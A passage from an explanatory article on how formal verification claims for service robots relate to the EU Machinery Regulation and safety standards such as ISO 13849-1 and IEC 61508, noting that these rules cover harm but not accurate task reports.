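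Neither experiment told people about a mathematical proof, so they don't show how users would react to a robot labelled "formally verified". But they suggest that some would take the label as a general recommendation. A more useful notice would give the conditions along with the claim. For example, it could state that the robot has a verified limit on entering the stair area on this floor, and that its reports of missing books are wrong about one time in twelve. That was the error rate for the simplified robot that searches each library twice.

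### What standards and the law require

The European Union's main law for robots as machines is the Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers must assess the risks, meet a list of essential safety requirements and keep technical documentation showing how they did so. Faults in a control system's hardware or software must not lead to hazardous situations. Machines that operate with varying levels of autonomy must stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times.

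The Regulation does not require a formal proof of any of this. A manufacturer can include one in the technical documentation, along with test results and calculations. An outside body must take part in assessing machinery that uses self-evolving machine learning to perform a safety function. Fixed planning rules like REBA's would not by themselves put a robot in that group.

The technical standard ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, and ISO 13482 covers personal care robots. Both build on general standards for control systems, such as ISO 13849-1, which grades safety functions from level a to level e. At level d, a safety function must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. That limit mainly reflects random hardware faults. The standard addresses software instead by prescribing how developers should specify, write and test it.

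IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics and software, recommends formal proof as a verification technique at safety integrity levels 2 and 3, and highly recommends it only at level 4, the strictest. IEC 62061, which adapts this approach to machinery, stops at level 3. A robot manufacturer can therefore use a proof as evidence but can also comply without one.

These rules cover only harm. A robot that wrongly reports a textbook missing, or searches the same room forever without endangering anyone, breaks none of them. A customer who wants guarantees about delivery and accurate failure reports has to put them in the contract, along with the conditions under which they hold.
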